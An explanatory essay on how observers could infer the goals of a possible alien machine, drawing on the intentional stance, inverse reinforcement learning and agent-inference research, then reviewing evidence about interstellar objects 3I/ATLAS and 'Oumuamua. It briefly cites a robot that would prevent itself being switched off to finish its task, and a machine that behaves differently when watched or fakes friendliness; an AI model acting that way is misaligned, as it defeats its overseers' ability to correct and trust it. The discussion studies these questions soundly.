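### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *True Believers* and other writings, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when we are entitled to say that something has beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the *physical stance*), or could read the program and assume that it runs as written (the *design stance*). Both would take far too long. It is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then to look for the best move (the *intentional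 stance*). On Dennett's view, we can credit a system with goals when doing so predicts its behaviour better than the physical or design stance does, even if it has no brain, feelings or anything else human.

Dennett allows that we can take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat, and say it closes its switch because it "wants" the room at 65 degrees and "thinks" the room is colder. But a thermostat does one thing by one mechanism, so once we understand the mechanism, talking about what it wants adds nothing. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a better example: an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many things it senses. "It wants food" covers exactly those behaviours, and no single chemical explanation does.

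The orbiting object is more like the thermostat so far. Gravity predicts its position next year very precisely, while "it wants to be near Earth" predicts only that it will be somewhere near Earth. That doesn't show that the object is a wreck, because physics predicts a parked car equally well whether or not someone is sitting in it. But suppose the object fired thrusters after a collision, unfolded a sail years later when its fuel ran low, and once used the Moon's gravity to turn itself around, and that it ended up back beside Earth each time. A goal would then be the simplest explanation for why three different mechanisms had the same result.

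Dennett's critics might reply that goals then exist only in the observer's interpretation. Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can guess at, with the view that it is more like having style. The course page *The intentional stance* retells his thought experiment about Martians who predict everything humans do from physics alone. Dennett thinks they would still miss something objective, the patterns in our behaviour that show up only to someone who treats us as having beliefs and desires. If he is right, a machine's goals are a real pattern in what it does, but observers need to see the machine in enough different situations to find that pattern, and forty years of coasting counts as only one situation.

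A response to a signal would not be enough to infer goals either. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (Wolfram Institute, 2022), Stephen Wolfram imagines a spacecraft that drops a probe into swirling patterns on a distant planet. The patterns change slightly, the spacecraft sends another probe, and soon it is having a sort of conversation with the weather. Wolfram argues that the weather's computations are as sophisticated as a brain's, but he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes to them. So if the object's surface flickered whenever radar hit it, we would learn little about what the object wanted, or whether it wanted anything.

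People usually guess at goals by comparing new behaviour with behaviour they already understand. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues, 2022) describes software designed to do the same for behaviour at a petrol station. In one example, a customer runs away from a stranger. The software compares this with two familiar events, a stranger approaching a customer to ask for directions and a customer running away from a burning car, which together suggest that the customer felt threatened. The method needs a library of cases whose explanations are known. For an alien machine, that library would contain humans, animals and machines built by humans, so the method would bring back the anthropomorphism that observers were trying to avoid.

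### Working backwards to a reward

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to find out what a natural system is optimising.

They describe the world as a list of states, with a choice of actions in each. Label the actions so that whatever the agent does in each state is called $a_1$. Its behaviour is optimal for a reward $R$ exactly when, for every other action $a$,

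$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

$R$ is a list of the rewards for being in each state. $P_a$ is a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $i$ to state $j$, and $P_{a_1}$ is the table for the action the agent takes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged, and the exponent $-1$ means the matrix inverse. The inequality must hold in every row.

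The part to the right of the first bracket is the same as

$$R+\gamma P_{a_1}R+\gamma^2P_{a_1}^2R+\dots$$

This is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps behaving as it does, with later rewards discounted. Multiplying by $P_{a_1}-P_a$ compares where the agent's own action leads with where the alternative leads. The condition therefore means that the agent could never do better by changing its behaviour.

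Take the simplest possible version of the orbiting object, with only two states, near Earth and elsewhere. It can choose to be near Earth at the next step or to be elsewhere, and either choice always works. Astronomers have seen it stay near Earth, and suppose that it would also come back if it were elsewhere, which nobody has seen. The condition becomes

$$\frac{R_{\text{near}}}{1-\gamma}-\left(R_{\text{else}}+\frac{\gamma R_{\text{near}}}{1-\gamma}\right)=R_{\text{near}}-R_{\text{else}}\;\ge\;0$$

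Even with a generous assumption, forty years of tracking shows only that the object gets at least as much reward near Earth as elsewhere. The reward could be 1 near Earth and 0 elsewhere, or 1,000 near Earth and 999 elsewhere. Nor can we tell what makes the place rewarding, which could be the life or the sunlight.

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the condition, because both sides are then zero whatever the agent does. So does any reward that is equal in all states, since no action could get the agent more of it. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero solution degenerate because it makes every other behaviour optimal too. Engineers learning from a human expert can reject it, because they know that the expert wants something. Nobody knows whether the orbiting object wants anything, and if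 it is a wreck, the zero solution is correct.

Ruling out a reward of zero everywhere still doesn't identify the goal. If some reward makes the observed behaviour strictly better than every alternative, infinitely many others do too, even if we ignore differences of scale. Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Komanduru and Honorio point out that they chose this rule to get a single answer. It may work well for a skilled driver, but we have no reason to think that an alien machine prefers what it does by a wide margin.

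It is more honest to report every reward that fits the behaviour than to pick one. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much data it takes to estimate the full set of such rewards accurately. The minimum grows with the cube of the number of steps in the task, so doubling the number of steps raises it about eightfold. Their calculation also assumes that the observer can try any action in any state and see where it leads, which astronomers with a telescope probably couldn't do.

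*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows how behaviour can reveal more about an agent's goals if its reward includes a bonus for keeping its choices partly random. Such an agent sometimes takes an option it likes less, so how often it takes each option suggests how strongly it prefers one to another. The orbiting object has only ever done one thing, so its behaviour doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

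### The guardian and the incompetent destroyer

All this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, which people often aren't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when observers don't know how rational an agent is. They split any agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour. A perfectly rational planner picks the best available action, while an agent with a flawed planner might forget things or give in to temptation. Observers have to infer both the reward and the planner from behaviour alone.

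The trouble is that many combinations produce exactly the same behaviour. For the orbiting object, they include:

- a rational machine that gets a reward for doing precisely what it does;
- a perfectly irrational machine that has the opposite reward and always picks the worst action available, so that it hates being near Earth and never leaves;
- a machine with no goal at all, whose planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.

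Even behaviour that seems revealing can be consistent with opposite goals. A machine that spent a century steering asteroids away from Earth could be competently protecting humanity, or it could want humanity dead but always choose actions that work against that goal.

Watching an agent for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible state. The observer still can't tell which combination of reward and planner produced the behaviour, because for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

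Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't necessarily rule out the incompetent destroyer, even though most people would dismiss it as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't if simplicity means *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates something. Every explanation has to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three combinations above is just that description plus a few lines of code. If the behaviour takes 10,000 bits to describe, they might take 10,100, and no other explanation could be much shorter. The guardian and the destroyer differ even less in length, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner.

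Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they can't prove it, that any account of a person's goals and failings that we would accept is longer than absurd accounts that fit the same behaviour. It would have to include, for instance, why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An alien machine might be easier to interpret. If somebody built it to do one job well, "it wants to sort dust and is good at it" could be about as short as any explanation of what it does. But "it wants dust left unsorted and fails at everything" would be about as short, so simplicity still wouldn't favour the sensible explanation.

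The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a favoured explanation can be written as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition.

Observers therefore have to assume something they can't learn by observing. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and think people use them whenever they judge one another's motives. We agree about each other as often as we do because we share many of these assumptions, though not all. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. We have no reason to expect the assumptions we share to fit an alien machine.

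The safest assumption seems to be that the machine is roughly competent. This is an assumption about its planner, not its reward, so it does not require the machine's motives to be human-like or directed at humans. It is also plausible on engineering grounds, because makers who wanted asteroids steered away from a planet would be unlikely to build a machine that wanted them to hit it but failed at everything it tried. Assuming competence rules out the incompetent destroyer, but not the watcher, the tenant or the wreck.

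Telling a guardian from a destroyer matters more for some purposes than for others. Armstrong and Mindermann want AI systems to help people get what they want, and a system that mistook our goals for their opposites would be a disaster. A government that only wanted to know whether the object was dangerous wouldn't need to tell the two apart if they would behave identically in every present and future situation. But it couldn't determine from behaviour alone whether the machine cared about us.

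### Agent or device

Observers might first ask whether the object has goals at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018) turned Dennett's stances into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, and an *agent* by what it is trying to optimise. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that something is an agent rather than a device. They tested the method on the paths of an object moving around a simple grid.

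Suppose the object near Earth would have a 90 per cent chance of still being there after forty years if it were dead, but only a 30 per cent chance if it were a working machine, because many of the goals a machine might have would have taken it elsewhere by then. With these invented numbers, forty years of staying put should cut the odds that it is a working machine to a third of what they were.

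Suppose the object then swerves around a piece of debris and returns to its old path. A dead object might do this once in 100,000 cases, if gas happened to leak from a tank at the right moments. If a working machine would do it once in a hundred cases, the odds that the object is an agent rise by a factor of a thousand, which easily outweighs the evidence from the forty quiet years.

A device could also be a working probe that follows one fixed rule, such as "fire the engine when Earth looks smaller than this". It wouldn't count as an alien machine in the sense of choosing its own actions, but we might still be able to infer its makers' goals from the rule. With enough rules, a device can imitate any agent. Whether a probe is classed as a device or an agent therefore depends on how heavily the calculation penalises long explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann found that simplicity is an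 unreliable guide here.

### Would it still bother?

Another approach is to change what the agent has to do to get an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention roughly like this: an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants but wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

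The test separates goals from side-effects. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he could get the money without it, but he would still start it if the car was going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, although he knew that would happen.

A hostile machine and an indifferent one might both destroy a city, but they would respond differently to a change in circumstances. A machine that wanted only the city's metal would leave the city standing if it could get the same metal elsewhere just as easily. If an earthquake was about to flatten the city, it would still come for the metal. A machine that wanted the people dead would attack even if it could get the metal elsewhere, but it could leave the killing to the earthquake.

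Humans could test whether the orbiting object is there to study Earth by broadcasting everything it might learn by staying, such as genomes, ocean surveys and live pictures from every continent. A machine that came to observe would no longer have to stay close, and might leave or at least turn its instruments elsewhere. A machine that was there for the sunlight would stay, and a broken one would do nothing.

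If the object didn't move, though, it might still be a watcher, because what counts as guaranteed depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he didn't intend to kill him that way, because he had no idea who was in the road. Similarly, a watcher that couldn't understand our broadcast, or suspected us of making it up, wouldn't believe it now had the information.

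The machine might also have more than one reason to stay. If it valued both the view and the sunlight, it would lose the sunlight by leaving, so supplying the information it gets from the view wouldn't be enough to make it go. Ward and colleagues deal with this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make another action just as good. In practice, somebody would have to think of the right set and then provide it.

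The purely behavioural version of the test matches what the agent intends only if the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning it would make the best choice for itself however circumstances changed. A watcher with an empty fuel tank fails this condition because it might want to leave but be unable to.

The test detects instrumental goals as well as final ones. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee and so intends to get the beans, run the coffee machine and prevent itself from being switched off before it has finished. It would skip any step that somebody else did for it. If the object left after receiving our broadcast, we would know it had wanted the information, but not whether it was curious about life or checking for a future rival.

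### Things it has never faced

Suppose observers knew what the machine wanted. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far they could then predict what it would do next, if it were an AI that always does what it believes is best. The paper also assumes that the AI's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where observers have watched it.

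One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, $d_1$ and $d_0$. In 40 per cent of patients, blood pressure has a particular value, $z$. Treatment $d_1$ works for all of these patients and $d_0$ works for half of them. If a second drug gave every patient blood pressure $z$, the AI's past behaviour wouldn't guarantee that it would choose $d_1$, even though that seems obvious. This is because nobody knows what the AI thinks would happen to the other 60 per cent of patients if their blood pressure changed.

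Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage that the AI could believe $d_1$ has over $d_0$ in the new situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. Let $Y$ be 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is

$$P_{d_1}(z,\,Y{=}1)+P_{d_0}(z,\,Y{=}0)-1$$

The first term is the share of all patients who have blood pressure $z$ and for whom $d_1$ works, and the second is the share who have blood pressure $z$ and for whom $d_0$ fails. The result is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Observers could be sure that the AI would reject $d_0$ only if the result were above zero.

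Neither term in the formula can be larger than the share of cases in which $z$ occurred. If $z$ occurred less than half the time, the terms can't add up to more than 1, so observers can't rule out either decision. If it never occurred, the result is −1, and past behaviour gives no information about the new situation. For the object near Earth, such situations would include a nuclear war, a human base on Mars and a spacecraft from Earth pulling up alongside it.

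Predicting the AI's decisions is even harder if it knows that its surroundings have changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that observers then cannot rule out any decision, however much data they have.

These results also assume that observers can see how well the AI is doing by its own standards, as hospital staff can when a patient gets better. If its real goal is hidden, predictions depend on how closely that goal follows something visible. In one version of the medical example, the AI has its own idea of health. When the visible measure shows a healthy patient, the AI's idea agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. The minimum for $d_1$ then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If nobody knows how the two are related, it falls to −1. Forty years of data on the orbiting object would leave the minimum at −1, because nobody has any measure of how well the object is doing.

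Bellot and colleagues find that the range narrows if we watch the same agent in several different settings, or if we know something about how its decisions work. The second brings back the design stance. For example, if a visiting spacecraft found that the object carried a telescope that had tracked Earth for decades, this would support the idea that the object is watching Earth more than another forty years of orbital data would.

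### Watcher, tenant or wreck

The three are easiest to tell apart when they would want different things. Gravity will eventually create such a situation. Asteroids that stay near Earth like this tend to shift, after some centuries, into orbits where they get much the same sunlight but spend most of their time far from Earth, sometimes on the other side of the Sun. Until then, the object has both a good orbit and a place near Earth, so its behaviour can't show which one it is after.

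| Change in circumstances | Watcher | Tenant | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object drifts into an orbit with the same sunlight, far from Earth | Comes back | Stays in the new orbit | Stays in the new orbit |
| A rock is about to hit it | Dodges | Dodges | Gets hit |
| Humans send it everything it could learn by staying | May leave | Stays | Stays |

Drifting away would distinguish the watcher from the other two, and the rock would tell the wreck from the tenant. A small push could start the drift early, so nobody would need to wait centuries. But a machine might take the push as an attack, so it would be wiser to look for natural accidents first.

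A watcher that didn't want humans to find it would be much harder to identify. It would have good reason to behave like a wreck, and would do so more carefully the more closely it believed we were watching. It could ignore a radio greeting without effort, but if it let itself drift behind the Sun, it would lose its view of us, perhaps for a century. Tests of the second kind are more informative, because a machine can only keep up the pretence by giving up something it wants. Even so, a very patient machine might accept the loss, or have a second probe take over.

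If the object turned out to be a watcher, we still wouldn't know whether it was watching humans or life in general. A base on Mars would help us tell. Mars has no known life, so a machine that turned some of its attention to a few dozen people there, and not to the bacteria they brought with them, would probably be interested in people.

It is harder to find out whether the machine cared what happened to those people, because watchers like Vinding's might protect us just to go on studying us. A caring machine would behave differently from them only where human lives were at stake and its own knowledge and safety were not. For example, a crewed ship might lose power near the object, too damaged to threaten it and carrying nobody it could learn much from. If the machine towed the ship home, that would be real evidence of concern, though it might also be hoping to win our trust. If it did nothing,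 we would learn less, since a caring machine might have promised its makers never to interfere.

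## What observations of a real object could show

Astronomers studying a real object from another star would have to establish that it is artificial, and then that it still acts, before they could ask what it is for. They could skip those steps with the bus-sized object because it had flat metal sides.

The order matters because the same observation can mean different things depending on the earlier answers. A comet that strays from the path gravity would give it has probably been pushed by escaping gas, but a spacecraft that does so may have fired an engine, and it then makes sense to ask about its intended destination. Occasionally one observation answers two questions. For example, a radio signal that only technology can produce would show that an object was both artificial and working. A dead probe could also have had a purpose worth knowing. Anyone who found Voyager 1 in a million years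 could tell from its cameras that its makers wanted to look at things.

The best recent test of this order is 3I/ATLAS, which the ATLAS survey telescope in Chile found on 1 July 2025. It is the third known interstellar object, after 'Oumuamua in 2017 and Borisov in 2019. According to NASA's *Quick Facts about 3I/ATLAS*, it was travelling at about 221,000 kilometres per hour, too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it. It passed around the Sun at the end of October and came no closer to Earth than 270 million kilometres, nearly twice Earth's distance from the Sun.

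### Nine grounds for suspicion

That same July, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025), in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, listed nine considerations in favour of an artificial origin. They called the paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and thought the object was by far most likely natural, probably a comet.

Most of the list concerned the object's path. It was moving within 5 degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit, but in the opposite direction. It would pass fairly near Venus, Mars and Jupiter, and a modest push could have sent it, or a probe from it, to Mars or Jupiter. It had come from the direction of the galaxy's crowded centre, where a faint moving dot is hard to pick out with a telescope. When it was closest to the Sun, it would be behind the Sun as seen from Earth. That was also the best place for a spacecraft to brake, because it would be moving fastest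 there, and a rocket gets the biggest change in energy from its fuel at its highest speed.

Hibberd and colleagues also discussed what such a spacecraft might be doing. It could brake behind the Sun so that nobody on Earth would see, and then arrive by surprise. Its distance from Earth would make sense if it was interested in planets where life might exist but wanted to stay out of our reach. But an interest in Earth would have explained a close approach at least as well, so the distance is little evidence of such an interest.

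The other two considerations were that the object looked too big to be an asteroid and showed no sign of gas. If it was bare rock, its brightness implied a diameter of about 20 kilometres, and interstellar rocks that size should be so rare that astronomers would not expect to see one. If it was a comet, dust around a much smaller body could make it look that bright, but a comet should also give off gas. Hibberd and colleagues said more observations should settle the matter.

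The Webb and SPHEREx space telescopes soon found large amounts of carbon dioxide, and the Gemini South telescope found cyanide. Karen Meech, who led the Gemini observations, told National Geographic that cyanide is typically the first molecule astronomers see in a comet approaching the Sun, and that it appeared at roughly the distance they expected. Astronomers estimated from Hubble images that the solid body was between 440 metres and 5.6 kilometres across. These findings resolved the earlier puzzles of the missing gas and the impossible size.

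DW reported that NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, said in November 2025, "This object is a comet," after a government shutdown had kept the agency quiet while speculation spread.

3I/ATLAS is an unusual comet. Popular Science's *3I/ATLAS comet is bursting with alcohol, surprising astronomers* reports measurements that make it one of the most methanol-rich comets ever seen. *Systematic and Statistical Uncertainties in the Non-Gravitational Acceleration of 3I/ATLAS* (2026) notes that its mix of light and heavy hydrogen and carbon atoms differs markedly from that of known Solar System bodies. Channel 24's *Учені досі спостерігають за міжзоряною кометою 3I/ATLAS* reports that gas flows away from the comet at about half the usual speed, perhaps because the gas contains so much carbon dioxide. It also describes strong traces of iron and nickel, even though the surface should be too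 cold for metals to evaporate.

Most of these oddities suggest an unusual birthplace. *JWST/MIRI Observations of Amorphous Silicates in Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS* (2026) found no crystals in the silicate dust, which suggests that the material was never heated much. *New Revelations About the Origin of Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS* (Williams, 2026) describes a study that also concluded that the comet formed in extreme cold. *JWST uncovers new clues about the origins of 'interstellar invader' comet 3I/ATLAS* (Cooper, November 2026) reported that its ice resembles that of bodies beyond Neptune more than that of our comets. Nobody has fully explained the metal vapour, but it would be a sign of engineering only if someone could say why a machine would give it off.

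### How surprising was the orbit?

Hibberd and colleagues described the orbit correctly, so its alignment with the planets still needs an explanation, which may just be coincidence.

Picture a line through the Sun at right angles to an object's orbit, pointing in a direction that depends on which way round the object travels. If orbits are random, the line is equally likely to point anywhere on a sphere. The chance that it points within 5 degrees of one particular direction, such as the one for an orbit exactly opposite to the planets', is

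$$\frac{1-\cos 5^\circ}{2}\approx 0.0019$$

or about 0.2 per cent, which is the figure Hibberd and colleagues give.

But they noticed the alignment before they calculated its probability. An orbit in the same direction as the planets could easily have seemed suspicious too, because it would have made it easier for a spacecraft to match speeds with a planet. If either direction would have counted, the chance doubles to about 0.4 per cent. If an angle of 10 degrees would also have been close enough to mention, the chance rises to 1.5 per cent.

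The bigger problem is that the orbit's tilt was only one of many features that could have looked strange. Others include the object's speed, shape, colour, spin, size and chemistry, and its timing. Suppose there are 20 such features, all independent, and that a natural object has a 5 per cent chance of looking strange on each. The chance that it looks strange on at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

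Most ordinary comets would therefore have something strange about them. Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. *Tensions in Cosmology* (2026) explains that when researchers report only their most anomalous result, as if they had predicted it, they exaggerate its significance. Even if each of the 20 features had a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing, at least one would appear about 8 per cent of the time.

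The claim about Venus, Mars and Jupiter has the same problem, though less obviously. Hibberd and colleagues kept the object's orbit fixed and varied its arrival time. They calculated that the chance of an alignment at least as good as the actual one was 5.5 per cent for Venus, 4.0 per cent for Mars and 2.2 per cent for Jupiter. They then multiplied these to get an overall probability of about 0.005 per cent.

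However, if the object had been better lined up with Venus and a little worse with Jupiter, the product could have been just as small, and the path would have looked just as remarkable. If $x$ is the product, the chance that three randomly placed planets would give one at least that small is

$$x\left(1-\ln x+\frac{(\ln x)^2}{2}\right)$$

This comes to about 0.3 per cent, sixty times the original figure. Hibberd and colleagues also chose their three planets after seeing the path. If they could have picked the best three of all eight, the chance rises to about 4 per cent. The object also did not pass very near all three. It passed Venus at about 97 million kilometres, which counts as close only because its orbit could hardly have brought it any closer.

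Even a rare coincidence may be far more common than alien probes. Suppose that one interstellar object in a million is a probe, and that every probe follows a path within 5 degrees of the planets' plane and moves around the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets. About 1,900 natural objects in a million would follow such a path by chance, so an object on that path would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being a probe.

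Hibberd and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to see patterns in random scatter and that it is hard to infer much from only three known objects.

### Tests named in advance

A prediction avoids the look-elsewhere effect if someone makes it before the result is known. Hibberd and colleagues made two such predictions. If the object or something it released was going to intercept Earth, the best arrival dates were between 21 November and 5 December 2025. To steer gently to Jupiter, the object would need an acceleration of about $5.9\times10^{-5}$ au per day squared, where one au is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

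3I/ATLAS stayed far from Earth and continued out of the Solar System, and nobody reported anything else arriving. *Nongravitational Motion of 3I/ATLAS Far from the Sun* (Królikowska, Spada and Dones, 2026) lists several estimates of the comet's acceleration. The two based on the longest runs of data put it at about $5.5\times10^{-8}$ au per day squared, roughly a thousand times too small for the Jupiter plan.

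Braking behind the Sun would also have shown up in the comet's later path, and some instruments could still observe the comet during that period. Królikowska and colleagues cite observations of its gas by a radio telescope in Spain and by JUICE, a European spacecraft, when it was at or near its closest point to the Sun.

They also show that an object's path reveals little about what is pushing it. They left out about 4,000 observations from the part of the orbit nearest the Sun, where escaping gas should push hardest, and still detected an extra push by comparing the distant parts of the orbit before and after. But they couldn't tell what kind of ice was producing it, because models based on water ice and on two more volatile ices fitted the path about equally well. Astronomers know that carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and water were escaping because telescopes detected the gases themselves.

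A cautious alien machine could disguise itself as a comet. Hibberd and colleagues point out that Stanisław Lem described such a disguise in his novel *Fiasco*, in which a human ship covered in an artificial crust gives off gas as it approaches an inhabited planet. Crawford also thinks that hiding aliens might make their activities look natural. Copying 3I/ATLAS would take some care, because its mixture of gases changed as it travelled. Carbon dioxide dominated far from the Sun, water became more important closer in, and carbon monoxide's share grew on the way out. It would be simpler to put a small machine inside a real comet. Telescopes couldn't rule that out for 3I/ATLAS or for Halley's Comet.

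### Listening for a transmitter

Astronomers also listened for radio signals. In *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) looked for narrowband signals, which cover a very small range of frequencies and which they say only technology can produce. Their sessions on the Allen Telescope Array in California began two days after the object was discovered.

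In 7.25 hours of data, their software recorded nearly 74 million hits. The team discarded the frequency bands most crowded with human transmissions, about 16 per cent of the total. The comet's speed relative to the telescope was changing, so a signal from the comet should have drifted by about 0.15 to 1 hertz per second, depending on its frequency. They kept only hits with a drift near that range, which left about two million.

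The team had also recorded a patch of sky slightly to one side of the comet. Any signal about as strong there as on the comet must have come from somewhere else, usually Earth. Discarding those signals left 211 to inspect by eye, and all of them were human interference. The result rules out a transmitter on the comet stronger than 10 to 110 watts, depending on the frequency, at the times and frequencies the team covered.

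Later searches were more sensitive. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) found no transmitter stronger than about 0.1 watts. Li, Tao and Zhang used China's 500-metre dish on four dates between October 2025 and January 2026 for *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026). Their search would have detected a transmitter of about 0.003 watts, much less than a mobile phone can transmit. *Periodic Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) describes a method for finding signals that repeat at regular intervals, which the earlier searches could have missed.

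These limits assume that a transmitter spreads its power evenly in all directions. One aimed at its home star could be much more powerful without being detected on Earth. A dead probe would transmit nothing, and Sheikh and colleagues note that Voyager will eventually stop transmitting too. Radio silence is therefore better evidence of whether an object is still active than of whether it is artificial.

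PBS's *Radio scans find no evidence of alien tech from interstellar comet 3I/Atlas* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by reporting that the comet appeared natural and free of alien technology. That conclusion is reasonable, but the comet's gas and dust support it much more than the radio scans do. In Scientific American's *Search for alien technology on interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*, Sofia Sheikh said the result didn't surprise her because all the other evidence already suggested an icy body from another solar system.

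### A purpose for 'Oumuamua

Loeb suggested a purpose for 'Oumuamua before anyone had shown that it was artificial. Its brightness changed by a factor of ten as it turned, so it was probably either very long or very flat. Something also pushed it away from the Sun, about four times as hard as 3I/ATLAS was pushed, although telescopes detected no gas coming off it. In 2018, Shmuel Bialy and Loeb proposed that 'Oumuamua was very thin and that sunlight was pushing it.

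In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, Loeb wrote that the object's flat shape might have been meant to collect sunlight to recharge its batteries, or to act as a dish for receiving signals from probes already on Earth or Mars.

He offered this only as a possibility, and it requires the object to be flat, artificial, and built to collect sunlight rather than, say, to be pushed by it. Someone who thought there was a 60 per cent chance that it was flat, a 10 per cent chance that a flat object like this was artificial, and a 30 per cent chance that such an artefact was for charging batteries should put the chance of all three at less than 2 per cent. The dish explanation also assumes that there are other probes for it to receive signals from.

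'Oumuamua left before astronomers could learn much more. Other researchers have proposed that it was a fragment of nitrogen ice from a planet like Pluto. The philosopher Christopher Cowie has argued that doubts about the natural explanations don't by themselves support an artificial one. Szocik and Loeb (2026), in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, accept his point. A weak natural explanation can still be better than the artificial one, and there may be natural explanations that nobody has thought of.

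### Loeb's scale

Loeb and two psychologists designed a scale for deciding which objects deserve more attention (Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb, 2025, *The Loeb Scale*). They modelled it on the one astronomers use for asteroids that might hit Earth. Levels 0 to 3 run from ordinary natural objects to ones with several persistent anomalies. At Level 4, an object has features that might indicate technology. Level 5 means suspected technology that no longer works, Level 6 means suspected technology that still works, and Level 7 adds behaviour whose intent is unclear or possibly hostile. Levels 8 to 10 are for confirmed alien technology, ranked by how much damage it would do if it hit Earth.

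The middle of the scale follows the three questions fairly well, with signs of technology considered at Level 4, activity at Level 6 and intent at Level 7. The top levels don't take intent into account, so a confirmed alien machine that wasn't going to hit Earth would be at Level 8 whether it was inactive, helpful or hostile.

Eldadi and colleagues gave Borisov a 0 and both 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS a 4. The 3I/ATLAS rating is hard to defend as a test of the scale, because Loeb first suggested the scale in an essay about that object. One criterion for Level 4 is a path unusually well aligned with the planets' orbits, and he had already noticed that 3I/ATLAS had such a path, so it was bound to do well on that criterion. The criterion covers travel in either direction, which supports the 0.4 per cent figure over the 0.2. The rating also relied on an apparent lack of gas, which later observations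 disproved.

The scale may be more useful for objects found after it was written. Eldadi and colleagues expect the new Vera Rubin Observatory to find perhaps one interstellar object every few months. But more objects will bring more coincidences. If astronomers check 40 objects for 20 independent features, and each feature has a 0.4 per cent chance of appearing on any one object by coincidence, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would have to decide in advance which features count, and report how many objects they had checked, to keep such a finding from looking more impressive than it is.

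Szocik and Loeb say the levels aren't probabilities of artificial origin and shouldn't be presented to the public as such. They see Level 4 as a reason to collect evidence while an object is still in range, if new observations could distinguish between explanations and would be worth the telescope time. This is sensible because an interstellar object may be observable for only a few months. They also say an object should lose priority when natural explanations account for what astronomers see, or when further observations are unlikely to help. By that standard, 3I/ATLAS no longer deserves special attention as possible technology, though Szocik and Loeb mention its Level 4 rating without revising it.

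### Friend or foe

Loeb's advice in Scientific American applies once people have reason to think they are dealing with a working alien probe. He recommends studying its behaviour to find out what data it is seeking, then seeing how it responds to our actions. If we have no choice left, he says, we should try to engage its attention in a way that serves our interests. He proposes that an international body such as the United Nations coordinate the response, with advice from experts in computing, physics and strategy. He also thinks we might need our own AI to interpret the alien one.

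His warning against sending mixed messages is especially good, because if one country greets a probe by radio while another fires a missile at it, and the probe leaves, nobody will know which action it was responding to. Trying one thing at a time would also allow the intervention test, in which humans supply what the machine seems to want and see whether it still acts.

We might not be able to tell whether a probe was friendly from the data it collected. A machine that photographed missile silos could be planning to destroy them or trying to prevent a nuclear war. It could also be indifferent to us, as Loeb seemed to expect in 2026, and be mapping the silos only because it was mapping everything.

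He warns that first impressions can mislead, as they did with the Trojan Horse. But a machine that faked friendliness at first could also fake it when responding to our actions, so we would learn most from its responses when pretending required it to give something up.

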